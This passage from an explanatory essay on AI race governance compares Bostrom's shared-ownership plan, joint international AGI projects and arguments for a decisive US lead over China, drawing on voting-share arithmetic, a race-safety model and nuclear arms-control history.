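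Bostrom thinks rivals would have less reason for hostility if they could share in the profits and decisions, and might be somewhat less willing to race. His plan relies on established property law, which is perhaps more dependable than a new institution. It also requires little change, because several AI companies already have foreign investors. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 brought the industry a little closer to the plan.

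He describes two versions of the arrangement. With several companies, it would look much like the present. With a single leading company, cooperating governments could subsidize it, let it buy its competitors and restrict their access to chips. Foreign countries would own part of the winner but might have to give up their own chance of winning.

The plan's effect depends on voting rights. In Bostrom's example, shares carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each, depending on their class. Suppose that 1% of a company's shares carry 1,000 votes each and the rest carry one. A country that owned 20% of the company in one-vote shares would have only 1.8% of the votes, while the holders of the 1,000-vote shares would have 91%. Bostrom would prefer votes to be spread widely, but he also suggests that the shares with more votes might go only to founders and to citizens of countries that accept a framework for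 responsible AI.

Share ownership might be fairer than nationalisation. Bostrom compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. He estimates a coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. A nationalised American project would score about 0.96 even if all Americans shared it equally, because the other 95.8% of the world's people would own none of it. This comparison covers only ownership. The American government would keep its power over the company in either case, so political influence might be distributed much less widely than the shares.

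A stake in the profits also does little to ease China's fear that AGI would give the United States military dominance. Even if China cared only about money, a 20% stake would lower its enmity by just a fifth, and the reduction would be smaller if military dominance was its main concern.

China would also have to believe that the United States would respect its shares once AGI had made them very valuable. Bostrom therefore suggests placing some of the company's data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promise. However, data centres abroad would be easier for spies to reach, and Trump said in November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build them. For now, foreign investment may give allies and neutral countries a useful stake, but it offers China too little control to replace an agreement between governments.

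### A joint international project

Other proposals would put governments in charge of a single project. Some follow the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states fund. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) prefer Intelsat, a group of countries that set up a satellite network in 1964. The United States began with 61% of Intelsat and other countries shared the rest, so it had a reason to join without insisting on complete control. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) went further by proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

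If the United States and China both joined such a project and closed their own, neither would have to cut safety work to get ahead of the other. Scientists from both countries would see the same results from inside the laboratory, a closer view than a foreign shareholder has, which would make deception harder. They could also stop to test a system for as long as they needed.

Bostrom objects that the governments and investors who now have power would gain too little from joining a shared project. International organisations are often slow, none of them runs a frontier project, and negotiations might take longer than developing AGI. A shared project would also need the same inspections as a limit on training, since a member might keep its own secret project. If the partners quarrelled, each could leave with everything it had learned and start racing from an equal position.

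Disagreement over who gives something up first could be enough to prevent an agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control atomic energy. The United States offered to destroy its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. China might similarly refuse to close its laboratories while American companies kept more capable models.

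A smaller joint project could avoid most of these problems. Governments could fund a laboratory to develop verification devices and study how AI systems fail, but leave the most capable models with their owners. The laboratory would not end the race, and its staff could not test everything they wanted to, but it would carry few of the four risks of working with a rival. It would also give the two countries a basis for a larger agreement if a serious accident made them want one.

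### Should democracies seek a decisive lead?

Many American officials and AI researchers would rather win the race than share the result. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would give the United States and its allies time to make AI safe, whereas a close race would force them to hurry. Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that democracies should build powerful AI quickly, keep advanced chips from their adversaries, and then offer a share of the benefits to countries that gave up competing.

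The 2013 model, in which a close second is the main danger, gives this view some support. The view also reflects a reasonable fear of what an authoritarian government might do with AGI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent believes that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A lead may even make talks possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead freed him to discuss AI with Xi, although Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

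Critics reply that China would respond before the United States could win. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that a state that saw its rival seeking dominance would try to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. A bid for a decisive lead could therefore start a conflict before it produced any security. It could also persuade China to spend more on its own project.

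In the 2013 model, the leader's safety is its lead divided by its rival's enmity. If the United States doubled its lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but in doing so doubled China's enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, safety would stay at 0.25. A longer lead makes the race safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity. Nobody has measured how much chip controls have changed the lead or the enmity. China protested against the American rule of 16 November on rented chips, but Xi still met Trump three days later and spoke in favour of cooperation on AI safety.

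Nuclear history offers some support for the idea that parity helps rivals reach agreements. The United States failed to get an arms control agreement while it alone had the bomb, and the first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles came in 1972, when the two arsenals were roughly equal. By then each country could strike back after an attack, so a small advantage mattered little. AI may be different, because a small advantage could grow quickly once AI systems help to build their successors. Two equal rivals would then have strong reasons to hurry unless each could verify that the other had stopped.

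The current American lead is probably too short for the strategy Aschenbrenner and Amodei had in mind. A lead of a few months would not give the United States lasting dominance, and Chinese developers have stayed close despite having far less computing power. The lead might be long enough for a limited offer, in which American developers would delay one large training run while engineers from both countries tested ways to verify a common limit, and resume if China refused to take part.
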